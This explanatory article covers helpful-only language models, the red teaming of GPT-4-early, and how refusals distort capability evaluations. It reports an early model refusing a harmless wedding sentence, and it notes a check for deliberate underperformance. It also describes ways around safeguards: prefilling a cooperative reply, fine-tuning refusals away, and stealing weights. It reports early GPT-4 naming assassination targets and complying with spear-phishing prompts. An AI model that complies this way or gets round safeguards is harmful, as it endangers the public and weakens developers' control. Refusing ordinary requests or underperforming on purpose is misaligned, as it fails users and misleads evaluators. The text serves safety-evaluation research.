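# Early access to helpful-only language models and what it reveals about testing before release

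## What is a helpful-only model?

A helpful-only model is a version of a large language model that follows instructions, much like the public version, but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including code and commands in current systems, by predicting one small piece at a time. Companies that sell access to large language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train them to refuse some requests. For example, the public versions normally refuse to help with a weapon or a computer virus.

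Refusals make it harder to find out how dangerous a model is, because a tester who gets one learns how the model behaves but almost nothing about what it could have written. Developers therefore keep a helpful-only version, which answers instead of refusing. Developers, some government institutes and a few outside experts examine this version before the public gets the finished product.

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before release, and gave them early versions with few safety measures. The *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, describes those versions. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. By 2026, such reports regularly included this kind of testing. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, specialists in biological and chemical defence worked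 mostly with a helpful-only version of the model.

### From text prediction to a finished product

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. The result is a base model, which has picked up a great deal of chemistry, law and programming but only continues text. Given the question "How do I descale a kettle?", it may produce an answer or five more household questions, because web pages contain both.

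The next stage is instruction training, in which the developer trains the model on many requests paired with good responses so that it learns to answer questions. Training on preferences then refines the answers. Human labellers compare several responses to the same request, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which response they would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI used it for GPT-4. Another model can also replace the labellers and grade responses against written principles.

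Refusal training uses the same methods as helpfulness training. The developer adds harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data and rewards the model for declining. A developer may well train for helpfulness and refusal in the same run, although textbook diagrams show refusal training as a separate, final step.

The remaining safeguards don't change the model's weights. Classifiers, which are separate models, scan requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. The developer also writes standing instructions that accompany each conversation, sets rules for accounts and monitors use. Two Anthropic products from September 2026 show how much these safeguards matter. Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted customers can reach directly, have identical weights but different safeguards. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable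 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead.

A helpful-only model has gone through pretraining, instruction training and preference training for helpfulness, but not refusal training. Testers also run it without classifiers, since these filters would block responses that the model is otherwise willing to give.

### Four versions that people confuse

Several other versions of a model also lack some of the usual safeguards, and published reports do not always keep them apart.

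| Version | Follows instructions | Training to refuse | Outer filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Unreliably | None as a separate step, though some refuse anyway | None |
| Early snapshot | Often, but with less training behind it | Not yet | None |
| Helpful-only model | Yes | Left out or undone | Off |
| Released model with its classifiers off | Yes | Yes | Off |
| Released model | Yes | Yes | On |

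A released model with its classifiers turned off still has refusal training in its weights, so it is not a helpful-only model. Confusing the two is the most serious mistake, and Anthropic itself encourages it by describing Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in the introduction to the 2026 system card. When Anthropic put 61 malicious requests to Mythos 5.1 as a coding agent, ten times each and without the production filters, the model refused 90.3% of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, refused 84.3% of the time on the same kind of test, also without the finished product's extra safeguards, according to the model report on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026).

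Anthropic tests whether a model can run a deceptive social media campaign in a simulated environment, and scores the outcome out of 32. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 in the two scenarios. The fully trained version would not take part, so a tester with only that version could not have measured the model's skill at this task.

An early snapshot is a copy of the model saved partway through training. It may refuse little because the safety training has not happened yet, but it also lacks whatever else the developer did afterwards. Comparing an early snapshot with the released model therefore mixes the effect of refusal training with the effect of all the other late training. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists two "partially-trained snapshots" and, separately, "a helpful-only snapshot" among the models whose test transcripts Anthropic checked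 for refusals and deliberate underperformance (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*).

Some models don't fit neatly into one row of the table. OpenAI describes GPT-4-early as fine-tuned to follow instructions, with minimal safety measures. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. GPT-4-early is therefore helpful-only in its behaviour, but it is also an early snapshot. The version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic gave its biology and chemistry testers was also an earlier snapshot, which the company calls representative of the final model.

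### Why testers do not simply use the base model

A base model has not been specifically trained to refuse requests, and every developer has one. OpenAI considered using GPT-4's base model for red teaming, a structured search for harmful behaviour by people acting as adversaries, but decided against it. The company explains in a footnote to the system card that the domain experts who did the red teaming found the base model hard to use effectively.

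A base model continues documents, so a toxicology expert who wants an answer must first write a document in which that answer would naturally come next. This is a separate skill that toxicologists have no particular reason to have. If the answers are poor, the tester cannot tell whether the model knows little or the expert framed the text badly.

Base models also refuse some harmful requests. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three small base models and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the time, and the chat versions built on them refused 90% of the time. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

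One likely cause of the refusals is the training data. Text from the internet now contains many transcripts of chatbots declining requests, and developers also filter or supplement the data. Commenters on the post pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of the pretraining data for Gemma 2, one of the three models, and that the data for a successor to Qwen 1.5, another of the three, included synthetic text and worked examples of instructions. But this cannot fully explain the refusals, because the third model, LLaMA 1, learned from web text that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the harmful requests. A later check in the same discussion found that Pythia 12B, an older research model, refused 13%. One commenter guessed that the label "assistant" in the prompt contributes, because assistants in ordinary writing have more scruples than henchmen and a text predictor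 would learn that pattern.

The exact rates deserve little weight, because Kissane and colleagues tested three models, none large by current standards, and warn that small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output a good deal. That instability is also a reason to avoid using base models for measurement. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that the refusals of one base model, Olmo-3-7B, depended on the first few tokens of its answer. An apologetic opening made it refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and other openings made it refuse less.

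Developers may also now start safety work during pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models that received safety interventions at different points in pretraining, and reports that those with earlier interventions were more likely to answer benign requests. If that approach spreads, testers will be able to infer even less about a model's safety training from the label "base model".

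### How a helpful-only version comes about

The clearest public description of a helpful-only model is in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which reports an OpenAI experiment on how bad behaviour spreads during training. The experiment used a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that never had safety training. OpenAI had removed safety-related requests and refusals from the data for the later stages of training, then trained the model against a reward model to answer every query. This version and the released GPT-4o had the same pretraining but different later training.

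Anthropic gives less detail. Its 2026 system card describes a helpful-only snapshot "with harmlessness safeguards removed" and, for the influence campaign test, a variant with "reduced harmlessness training". Neither phrase makes clear whether the company skipped the refusal training or undid it later, and "reduced" is a weaker claim than "removed".

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can also make a helpful-only version. Anyone can download the weights and train the model further, and the developer can't prevent it, so the public can have a helpful-only version soon after release. In *Jinx*, Zhao and Dong (2025) produced helpful-only variants of models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. On a set of 100 harmful requests, the refusal rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 99% to 2%, and the altered DeepSeek-R1 refused none. Most variants scored slightly lower on tests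 of reasoning and instruction following, with larger drops for the smallest models.

Even models that developers build to be helpful-only do not always comply. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mention in a footnote that their helpful-only o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, still refused in some domains. Anthropic found that its helpful-only Mythos 5.1 refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, but judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. "Helpful-only" is best understood as a matter of degree, so a report that uses the term should give the model's refusal rate.

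Many reports call a helpful-only model a "pre-mitigation model" and call testing it "pre-mitigation evaluation", while "post-mitigation evaluation" tests the model with its safeguards in place. The name suggests that the developer first trained a capable model and then added the safeguards. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) adopt the term because it is common, but they point out that a developer may train for helpfulness and refusal together. In that case, no finished assistant exists from before the mitigation. Stopping training earlier yields a worse assistant, so the developer has to build a helpful-only model specially for the tests.

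Developers can also begin mitigation before there is an assistant, by filtering the pretraining data. OpenAI removed some of the erotic content from GPT-4's pretraining data, which affected every later version, including GPT-4-early. A helpful-only model therefore lacks refusal training but still reflects any filtering of the data it was trained on.

Loose labels make it harder to tell how often a model refuses. Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI found that Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without making clear how often they refused, and that Meta's models "without guardrails" still refused requests in Meta's cybersecurity tests. They propose that, at a minimum, a pre-mitigation model should comply fully with any request it is able to carry out. Neither the helpful-only o3-mini nor the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 quite meets that standard.

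### Capability, propensity, elicitation and uplift

Nearly every report on these tests uses four terms, including capability and propensity. Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Suppose a model can write a correct sonnet whenever a user asks for one, but answers nine out of ten requests for "a poem about autumn" with free verse. The model is capable of writing sonnets but has a propensity for free verse. A tester who only asked for a poem about autumn could easily conclude that the model was bad at sonnets.

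A model's refusals reflect its propensities (what it tends to do) rather than its capabilities (what it can do). Safety training mostly changes how a model responds to a request, and much of the relevant knowledge can remain in the weights, so evaluators want to measure capabilities and propensities separately. Bowen and colleagues note that the second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked for separate measurements and counted refusal of dangerous requests under propensity.

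Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The experiment on opening tokens is a harmless example with an unusually large effect. Without help, the base model Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of the problems in a standard mathematics test. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues supplied the first two tokens of each answer and let the model write the rest, it solved 78%. A version of the same base model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. The two tokens contained no mathematics and the base model's weights were unchanged, so a tester who relied on the 42% score would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

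The same caution applies to tests of dangerous skills. A model's score is a lower bound on what it can do, and how far the score falls below its actual ability depends on how hard the testers worked to elicit that ability. Using a helpful-only version removes refusals but not the other obstacles to elicitation.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with other available means. If people filling in a complicated tax return get 60% of the entries right with a search engine, and a second group gets 75% right with the search engine and the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Both groups have the search engine because a model that only repeats what anyone can look up provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. The scale Anthropic gives its expert red teamers starts from the same baseline. A score of 0 means the model offers nothing useful beyond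 textbooks and a simple web search, and a score of 4, the highest, means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

Anthropic has used the two-group design to test how much Claude helps people plan to acquire biological weapons. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan, which outside graders scored against a detailed rubric. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. If the second group had used the released model, refusals would have reduced the difference between the groups, and the result would have reflected Anthropic's safeguards as well as the model's knowledge.

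## What did the first outside testers of GPT-4 see?

OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to more than 50 outside experts and a few customers. Nathan Labenz belonged to both groups. He had co-founded Waymark, a small American company that makes video advertisements with AI, and has given the most detailed public account of the early model.

Labenz told his story twice. Two weeks after the release, his co-host interviewed him on their podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. He told it again in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, rebroadcast an hour of the second account and questioned him about it. The two accounts describe the model in much the same way but differ on how his testing ended. In March he said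 that the programme "wound down", and in November he said that OpenAI had removed him from it. He explained that telling the full story earlier would have felt like an attack on the company.

### The customer preview

Waymark paid OpenAI a couple of thousand dollars a month for a licence that came with technical support, and Labenz had become a regular source of feedback. In late August 2022, OpenAI gave Waymark a preview of a new model under a code name. Labenz soon guessed that it was GPT-4. As he recalled on The Cognitive Revolution, the preview handled only text and had no chat window. It could take in about 8,000 tokens at a time, enough for roughly 45 minutes of conversation. He had recently stepped down as chief executive, so he could drop his other projects and test the model full-time for two months.

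Labenz started with tasks that earlier models had failed. Waymark's scripts must fit a 30-second advertisement, but earlier models could not count words reliably. When he asked for opening sentences of exactly seven words for children's stories, the new model got the length right every time. It also wrote a usable Waymark script from instructions alone, which no previous model had come close to doing.

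OpenAI's own staff seemed less sure of how useful the model was. They interviewed Labenz as a customer and asked whether it might be useful for knowledge work. By his account on 80,000 Hours, he replied that he already preferred it to going to the doctor. The staff told him they had been excited about earlier models too, but users had not always found them as useful as the company expected.

### Replaying real consultations

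Language models sometimes invent facts, and a layperson has trouble spotting them in medicine or law. So Labenz re-enacted consultations from his own life, where he already knew what the professional had asked, what they had diagnosed or advised, and what happened next. He told the model in a sentence or two that it was, say, a dentist seeing a patient, and then played himself.

Years earlier, a dentist had stuck a lump of white material to the back of one of Labenz's teeth, on the theory that pressure from his tongue would realign the tooth. Labenz described the lump to the model and asked what it could be. The model listed several possibilities and wrote that none of them sounded like standard practice. It also wrote that dentists often harden one such material with ultraviolet light, which Labenz had not mentioned but now remembered. It then recommended grinding the lump off, as his real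 dentist had done, except that it also predicted a numbing injection.

He repeated the exercise with a doctor, a car mechanic and an immigration lawyer whom his family had consulted about a student visa for their au pair. He also tried less formal roles, in one session playing his grandmother, who was nearly 90 and could not find an email on her phone. He gave the model his own trick of having her read out every word on the screen whenever they got stuck. It worked, though not at the first attempt. At the prices OpenAI later set, a consultation that filled the model's 8,000-token context window would have cost about a dollar.

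These were good test cases in that they were real and had known outcomes, and the dental one was so unusual that the model could hardly have copied the answer from a web page. Labenz also said that most of the successes came at the first try. But he wrote the prompts, played the patient and judged the answers himself, all from memory, and a person who knows the diagnosis can easily drop a hint without noticing. The dentist the model agreed with could also have been wrong. The replays are convincing evidence that the early model could conduct a competent consultation, but they can't show how often it would get one wrong.

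OpenAI had told its testers not to run benchmarks, which are standard, scored sets of questions. Labenz found the rule strange and got around it by typing in individual benchmark questions by hand. At least twice during his two months of testing, researchers who could test only public models published papers reporting that AI systems could not do a particular task. He tried a few examples on the unreleased model, and it performed at about human level. He admitted that his checks were very limited.

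### Delegating work to copies of itself

Labenz also wanted to know whether the model could pursue a goal too large for its 8,000-token memory. With the model's help, he wrote a program that ran whatever code the model produced and returned any error messages so the model could fix the code. In the prompt, he told the model that its memory was limited and that it could break a goal into smaller ones and hand each to a fresh copy of itself. The copies could delegate further, and their results passed back up to the original.

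The model understood the arrangement almost immediately. It split goals up sensibly and wrote reasonable instructions for its copies, which Labenz thought no earlier model could have done. When it failed, the cause was usually a small mistake in the details.

The clearest failure concerned Queen Elizabeth II, who died in September 2022, after the model's training data ended. Labenz asked the model whether she was alive. The prompt gave the current date and the training cutoff, so the model recognised that it needed to check. It searched the web, found suitable pages and wrote code to read them. But the code looked for a headline containing an exact phrase, such as "Queen Elizabeth dies". The headline used different words, so the code returned "no", and the model concluded that the Queen was still alive. Labenz had added a final step in which the model reviewed its own work, but it judged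 the code reasonable and approved the answer. Warning the model that it tended to be overconfident about how websites were laid out helped a little, but he never solved the problem.

These experiments made him less worried that the model could escape human control. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested a similar set-up for OpenAI, also found early versions of the model ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources.

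### "Totally amoral"

After a couple of weeks, Labenz asked OpenAI what it was doing about safety, and the company invited him to join the red team's Slack channel. He then began making harmful requests, and the model fulfilled them without lecturing him. It wrote hateful material, produced code for attacking websites and discussed plans for mass violence over many rounds of conversation. In one conversation he played an activist who wanted to slow down AI and kept rejecting the model's suggestions as too mild. It eventually proposed assassinating people in the field and, when he asked, named some targets.

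He later tried similar questions on two older products, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and the coding assistant Copilot. They also answered, but too superficially to have been of much use. The lack of refusals was not new, but GPT-4 was the first model he had used whose harmful answers were good enough to matter.

Labenz thought the behaviour followed from the training. If people reward a model for satisfying the user, it learns to do so, and nothing in the process separates decent requests from terrible ones. He called the result the "purely helpful" version. His explanation is partly inference, because OpenAI did not tell the testers how it had trained the model. He also suspected that this kind of training could make a model more dangerous than a base model, since it is harder to get harmful material out of a base model.

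A researcher with separate access to GPT-4's base model had a very different experience. They wrote the beginning of a text, generated four continuations at a time and picked one to develop. They found the base model much more intelligent than its GPT-3.5 counterpart, with a better grasp of technical ideas, but very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. A clumsy or inconsistent passage could derail the continuation, and sometimes the model ended the text altogether. These are one enthusiast's impressions, but they fit OpenAI's decision not to build its red teaming around the base model.

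By the end of the two months, Labenz expected GPT-4 to transform the economy. On The Cognitive Revolution, he called the early version "totally amoral" because it would do anything a user asked with almost no hesitation. Yet he believed it was probably safe to release even in its raw form.

By "safe" he meant that the model was not powerful enough to get out of control or, as he added in November, to help someone cause a catastrophe. He accepted that it could harm a user or help somebody do something terrible, and he thought no company could responsibly release such a model to its customers. He urged OpenAI to do ten times as much safety work as it planned. The failed experiments with delegation support his view that the model would not escape control. They have little bearing on whether it could help a determined person make a weapon, which was a question for the specialists on the red team.

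### What OpenAI would not tell him

Labenz was more worried about the next model than about GPT-4. He asked OpenAI whether it would release the version he was testing, and staff assured him that it would not. They had no timeline to give him, and they would not say what conditions the model had to meet before launch. When he asked how the company would control a more powerful successor, they said it had a plan but they could not describe it. On 80,000 Hours, he said he wanted some reason to believe that the company's control over its models was keeping up with their power, and that he was not after trade secrets.

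The red team did not reassure Labenz. It was small, and many of its members seemed barely engaged. They had expertise in their own fields, but few showed much skill with language models. In 2022, users often had to word prompts carefully to get good answers. One tester reported that the new model was no better than GPT-3, but Labenz was sure the tester had prompted it badly. He posted better prompts, and for a while he wrote about half the messages in the channel. OpenAI offered the testers little coaching, so some of them may well have underestimated GPT-4 in their reports.

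The testers saw three or four versions over the two months. One was a "Safety" edition that OpenAI said should refuse requests in every unsafe category. It refused when Labenz asked directly how to kill as many people as possible, but when he supplied the opening words of a cooperative reply, the model continued the reply and answered. Every simple trick of this kind he tried worked within minutes. OpenAI staff at first told him they could not reproduce the problem, so he offered screenshots.

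Labenz wrote reports for the programme's staff and for more senior people at OpenAI. He also warned the staff that he might have to take his concerns to someone above them, and they neither encouraged nor forbade it. Several well-informed friends advised him to approach a member of OpenAI's board. The board member he spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, and was confident of getting access if necessary. Labenz was astonished, and urged the board member to try the model and look into the gap between what it could do and how well OpenAI could control it.

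Soon afterwards, the red team's organisers called Labenz to a video meeting and ended his participation because another tester had told them he was talking to people about the project. Labenz believes the tester feared that news of such a capable model would speed up the race to build more. The board member then wrote that Labenz had been guilty of "indiscretions" and that the board member would pursue the matter internally.

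This part of the story relies on Labenz's account. He names none of the people involved, and he warned that his memory of the conversation with the board member may have changed with retelling. He doubted that his complaint had caused Altman's dismissal a year later, though he thought it might have had some early influence. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, cautioned that nearly everyone involved in that dispute denied it was about a specific disagreement over safety.

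### How his judgement changed

Labenz began to think better of OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The company had built it on the weaker GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, which he took as a sign of caution. On the first day he ran his old red-team prompts through it. People quickly found ways around its refusals, but this now took some ingenuity, and he judged it far better than the "Safety" edition. He emailed OpenAI to say so. When he later advised the company to tell its testers more, it acknowledged that it had learned from the first programme and would do some things differently.

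The following year, OpenAI also promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of much more capable systems, joined other developers in an industry safety forum and committed at the White House to independent testing before release. Labenz wrote to Wiblin in August 2023 that he could hardly imagine a much better "game board" for approaching human-level AI. During his testing he had feared that OpenAI's safety effort was negligent. By November he considered it serious and "pretty good", although he was not sure it would be enough.

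He came to accept that OpenAI had told him the truth when it said he had seen only a narrow slice of its work, at a very early stage. He revised his opinion of OpenAI, but he did not take back anything he had said about the early model.

One of Labenz's original complaints still stood after he changed his mind. During the red teaming, he had told the model to play a criminal who tricks a person into revealing private information. The prompt used the term "spear phishing" (a scam that targets a particular person) and mentioned jail, to give the model clear reasons to refuse. GPT-4-early complied, as did the version OpenAI launched in March 2023 and the June update. Labenz reported the problem after each update and received polite thanks. GPT-4 Turbo, released that November, refused the blatant prompt but still complied with a subtler one. He had kept quiet about the details partly to avoid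 encouraging criminals and partly because Waymark valued its relationship with OpenAI. Other testers who depend on a developer's goodwill may have similar reasons to keep quiet.

### What the other testers found

Labenz was not a typical member of the red team. For *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), the *Financial Times* spoke to more than a dozen members, including Labenz, academics, lawyers, teachers and security researchers. The experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, whereas Labenz must have spent several hundred. Most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour.

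Many of these testers thought OpenAI had assessed the model rigorously, whereas Labenz had a much lower opinion of the red team in late 2022. Timing may partly explain the difference, because he left after two months and the programme ran for about six. When Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations asked about cyberattacks on military systems, the model gave more detailed instructions than she had expected. She and other security testers then saw its answers become considerably safer. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, told Murgia that OpenAI had done well at removing overt toxicity. He had tried hard to get the model to talk him into conversion therapy, but it kept resisting.

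Testers who looked at other subjects or languages were less satisfied. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, compared answers in English and Farsi and found that the Farsi answers contained more invented names, numbers and events. She also found that stereotypes about marginalised communities persisted in later versions. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, noticed prejudice in the model's answers about particular groups. Asking the model to do something forbidden would not have revealed these faults, and refusal training is not designed to correct them.

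Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. He had connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place that could make the compound. In the system card, OpenAI says its red teamers got the model to alter some known biochemical compounds but could not get it to engineer new ones. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI required more for "engineering" a substance than White did for suggesting one. The *Financial Times* does not report any test of whether his compound would have worked.

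OpenAI's testers also compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. The model shortened research time, in some cases by several hours, without making the research less accurate. But its answers were often vague or impractical, and longer ones contained more mistakes. This finding is much narrower than what a reader might conclude from White's story, and it comes closer to measuring uplift.

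Several testers doubted that any exercise before release could find everything. Aviv Ovadya of Harvard University argued for stronger checks in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* (2023). Paul Röttger, who worked on detecting online hate, told Sifted, a European technology publication, that developers were getting better at handling known risks but that wider use would reveal unknown ones. Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested whether GPT-4 could aid criminals. According to CSET's summary of her view, she wanted a public register of incidents because systems behave differently in real use.

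### GPT-4-early beside GPT-4-launch

The system card shows how the raw model, GPT-4-early, and GPT-4-launch, the version OpenAI trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, answered the same prompts. It prints their answers side by side. The early model usually complied and the launch model usually declined, but the examples include some awkward exceptions.

| What the prompt asked for | GPT-4-early | GPT-4-launch |
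|---|---|---|
| Ways to kill many people for very little money | Gave ideas, with a remark about ethics | Refused |
| Websites that sell unlicensed guns | Named sites and warned about scams | Refused |
| An antisemitic statement that would get past Twitter's moderators | Suggested disguised wordings | Wrote a hostile sentence in more formal language |
| A program that scores attractiveness by race and gender | Wrote it | Also wrote it, with a caveat |
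| A sentence about who is getting married | Offered several sentences | Declined, because it could not discuss individuals |

In the examples about antisemitism and attractiveness, the later training changed the tone more than the substance. OpenAI notes that adding a caveat may not be enough to discourage harmful use. It included the harmless question about a wedding to show that GPT-4-early assumed a couple would be a man and a woman. The launch version avoided the assumption by not answering, which was little better for a user who only wanted a sentence.

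The pairs cannot show how often either version behaved in these ways. OpenAI warns that it "cherry picked" the examples to illustrate particular dangers, and that they are not "zero-shot", meaning that the model had some preparation beyond a bare request. Labenz's experience suggests that GPT-4-early rarely refused, but the examples do not establish that it gave such answers every time. OpenAI separately measured how likely different versions were to produce forbidden content, using sets of prompts designed to draw it out.

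OpenAI notes that the launch version could also handle longer texts and, in some cases, solve problems better than the versions the Alignment Research Center had tested. The outside experts who tried GPT-4 in 2022 therefore saw a model that was less restrained than the public version but, in some respects, less capable.

OpenAI chose testers with research or industry experience in the risks it wanted to examine, so they tended to be highly educated and to have ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company thought this had probably affected how they probed the model and how they interpreted its answers. It also acknowledged that its way of finding testers favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies.

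## What does a helpful-only model show that the released model hides?

The side-by-side answers from GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch show individual refusals, but most tests of dangerous skills use hundreds of questions and measure the share a model gets right. A tester who scores a released model this way has to decide how to count the questions it refused, and no method reliably recovers what the model could have answered.

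### The arithmetic of refusals

In an invented example, a test has 200 questions on a hazardous subject, and a model can answer 140 of them correctly (70%). The released version refuses 80 questions, including 60 that it would have got right. It answers the other 120 and gets 80 right.

If the tester counts refusals as wrong answers, the model scores 80 out of 200, or 40%. If the tester leaves refusals out, it scores 80 out of 120, or 67%. The second figure is close to the 70% of questions the model can answer, but only by chance. Leaving refusals out gives the right result only if the model can answer the same share of the refused questions as of the others. Throughout the next table, the model can answer 140 of the 200 questions and refuses 80, and only the number of refused questions it could have answered changes.

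| Refused questions the model could have answered | Score with refusals counted as wrong | Score with refusals left out | True ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 80 | 55% | 92% | 70% |
| 56 of 80 | 42% | 70% | 70% |
| 60 of 80 | 40% | 67% | 70% |
| 80 of 80 | 30% | 50% | 70% |

A tester who has only the released model cannot tell which row applies. In the original example, the tester sees 80 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 80 refusals, so the true score could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. That range is always as wide as the refusal rate. A 1% refusal rate therefore adds little uncertainty, but a rate of 40% makes the score nearly useless.

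Even a low refusal rate can make a test misleading if the model refuses the questions that matter most. Suppose that 10 of the 200 questions cover the steps at which amateurs usually fail, and the model refuses exactly those 10. The refusals change the overall score by at most 5 percentage points, but the tester has learned nothing about the steps that matter most for judging whether the model is dangerous. Refusal training makes this pattern likely because it targets the most harmful requests. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a safety benchmark for military uses, found few refusals overall (Qwen 3 Next 80B refused 1.7% of the questions). However, the refusals tended to be concentrated in high-consequence questions, such as when soldiers may engage a target or how they must handle detainees.

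More capable models can also refuse more often. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) measured how often models produced biological sequences with predicted harmful functions. Models that refused some requests were, on average, more capable in biology than models that refused few, and they still produced plausible harmful sequences when they complied. Ranking these models by refusal rate would have made some of the more capable ones look safer.

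Evaluators have not agreed on how to count refusals. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) notes that tests of persuasion have no common protocol. Evaluators can score a refusal as zero, which measures the model as the public encounters it, or exclude refusals, which measures the model only when it complies. Both methods are legitimate, but neither gives the 70% figure.

Testers may not notice every refusal. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) counted blank responses and deflections, in which a model avoids the question without openly declining. Claude 4.5 Opus deflected once for every 3.5 open refusals. A scoring program that only looks for phrases such as "I cannot" would mark those deflections as wrong answers, and the tester would attribute them to gaps in the model's knowledge.

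### A score of zero

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested the model with long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to releasing the agent (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Human experts score about 20% on this test, but the safety-trained version of gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer.

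OpenAI then built a helpful-only version by training the model further and rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general scientific ability held up. With web browsing and extra biology training, the model scored above the expert baseline on the same questions. Some of that gain reflects new skill rather than ability that refusals had hidden. Still, a reader who saw only the 0.0 would have wrongly concluded that the model knew nothing about the subject.

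The same experiments show where a helpful-only version makes no difference. The original gpt-oss never refused on OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, and further cybersecurity training improved its score on the hardest hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. For comparison, Wallace and colleagues used the released version of another model, o3, because it refused only 0.7% of the time. Most of the biology tests used harmless-looking questions about laboratory work, which the safety-trained gpt-oss usually answered.

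### When one refusal ends the run

Many tests now require a model to work as an agent, carrying out a long task step by step with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a refusal at any step can make the whole task fail.

Even a low refusal rate adds up over a long task. In another invented example, a task takes 40 steps and the model has a 2% chance of refusing at each one, independently of the others. It would get through all 40 steps without refusing in about 45% of runs (0.98^40). If it could complete the task 70% of the time when it never refused, the tester would see it succeed in about 31% of runs. With 100 steps, only 13% of runs would have no refusals, and the success rate would be about 9%. Real refusals are unlikely to be independent, because they cluster around particular steps, so these figures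 illustrate only the direction of the error.

Excluding refused runs helps less on long tasks than on separate questions. A model that refuses at step 38 has already done most of the task, and excluding the run discards that evidence. The remaining runs also tend to be the ones that never reached a sensitive step. *MemRiskBench* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, counts a refusal as a failure by default, although refusing is the safe outcome in two of its risk categories. It therefore also reports scores that count those refusals as passes. These scores are fairer to a cautious model but don't show whether it could have finished the task.

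Wintermute and colleagues tested current products on 61 routine biology research tasks adapted from published work, using 16 combinations of a model and the software that operates it. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. In most combinations, the provider's filter blocked more requests than the model refused. With GPT-5.5, for instance, the filter blocked 40% of the tasks and the model refused another 4%. The 4% is a minimum, because the model might also have refused some of the requests that the filter blocked. With refusals this common, an outside tester who uses the public product can learn rather little about the model's skill at biology.

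### Why the unrestricted score matters

Bowen and colleagues argue that what a model can do without its safeguards matters even if the public only gets the released version, because people can get past the safeguards in several ways. They can use jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying, as Labenz did with OpenAI's "Safety" edition. They can also misuse a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a company's model on their own data. When Bowen and colleagues wrote in early 2025, Google let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models without restricting the data, which made the safeguards trivial to remove.

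Stealing a model's weights would bypass more of these safeguards at once. A thief or disloyal employee with a copy can run the model without the company's filters, account rules or monitoring, and can train away its refusals. If the company has kept a helpful-only version for testing, the thief may be able to copy that instead and skip the training.

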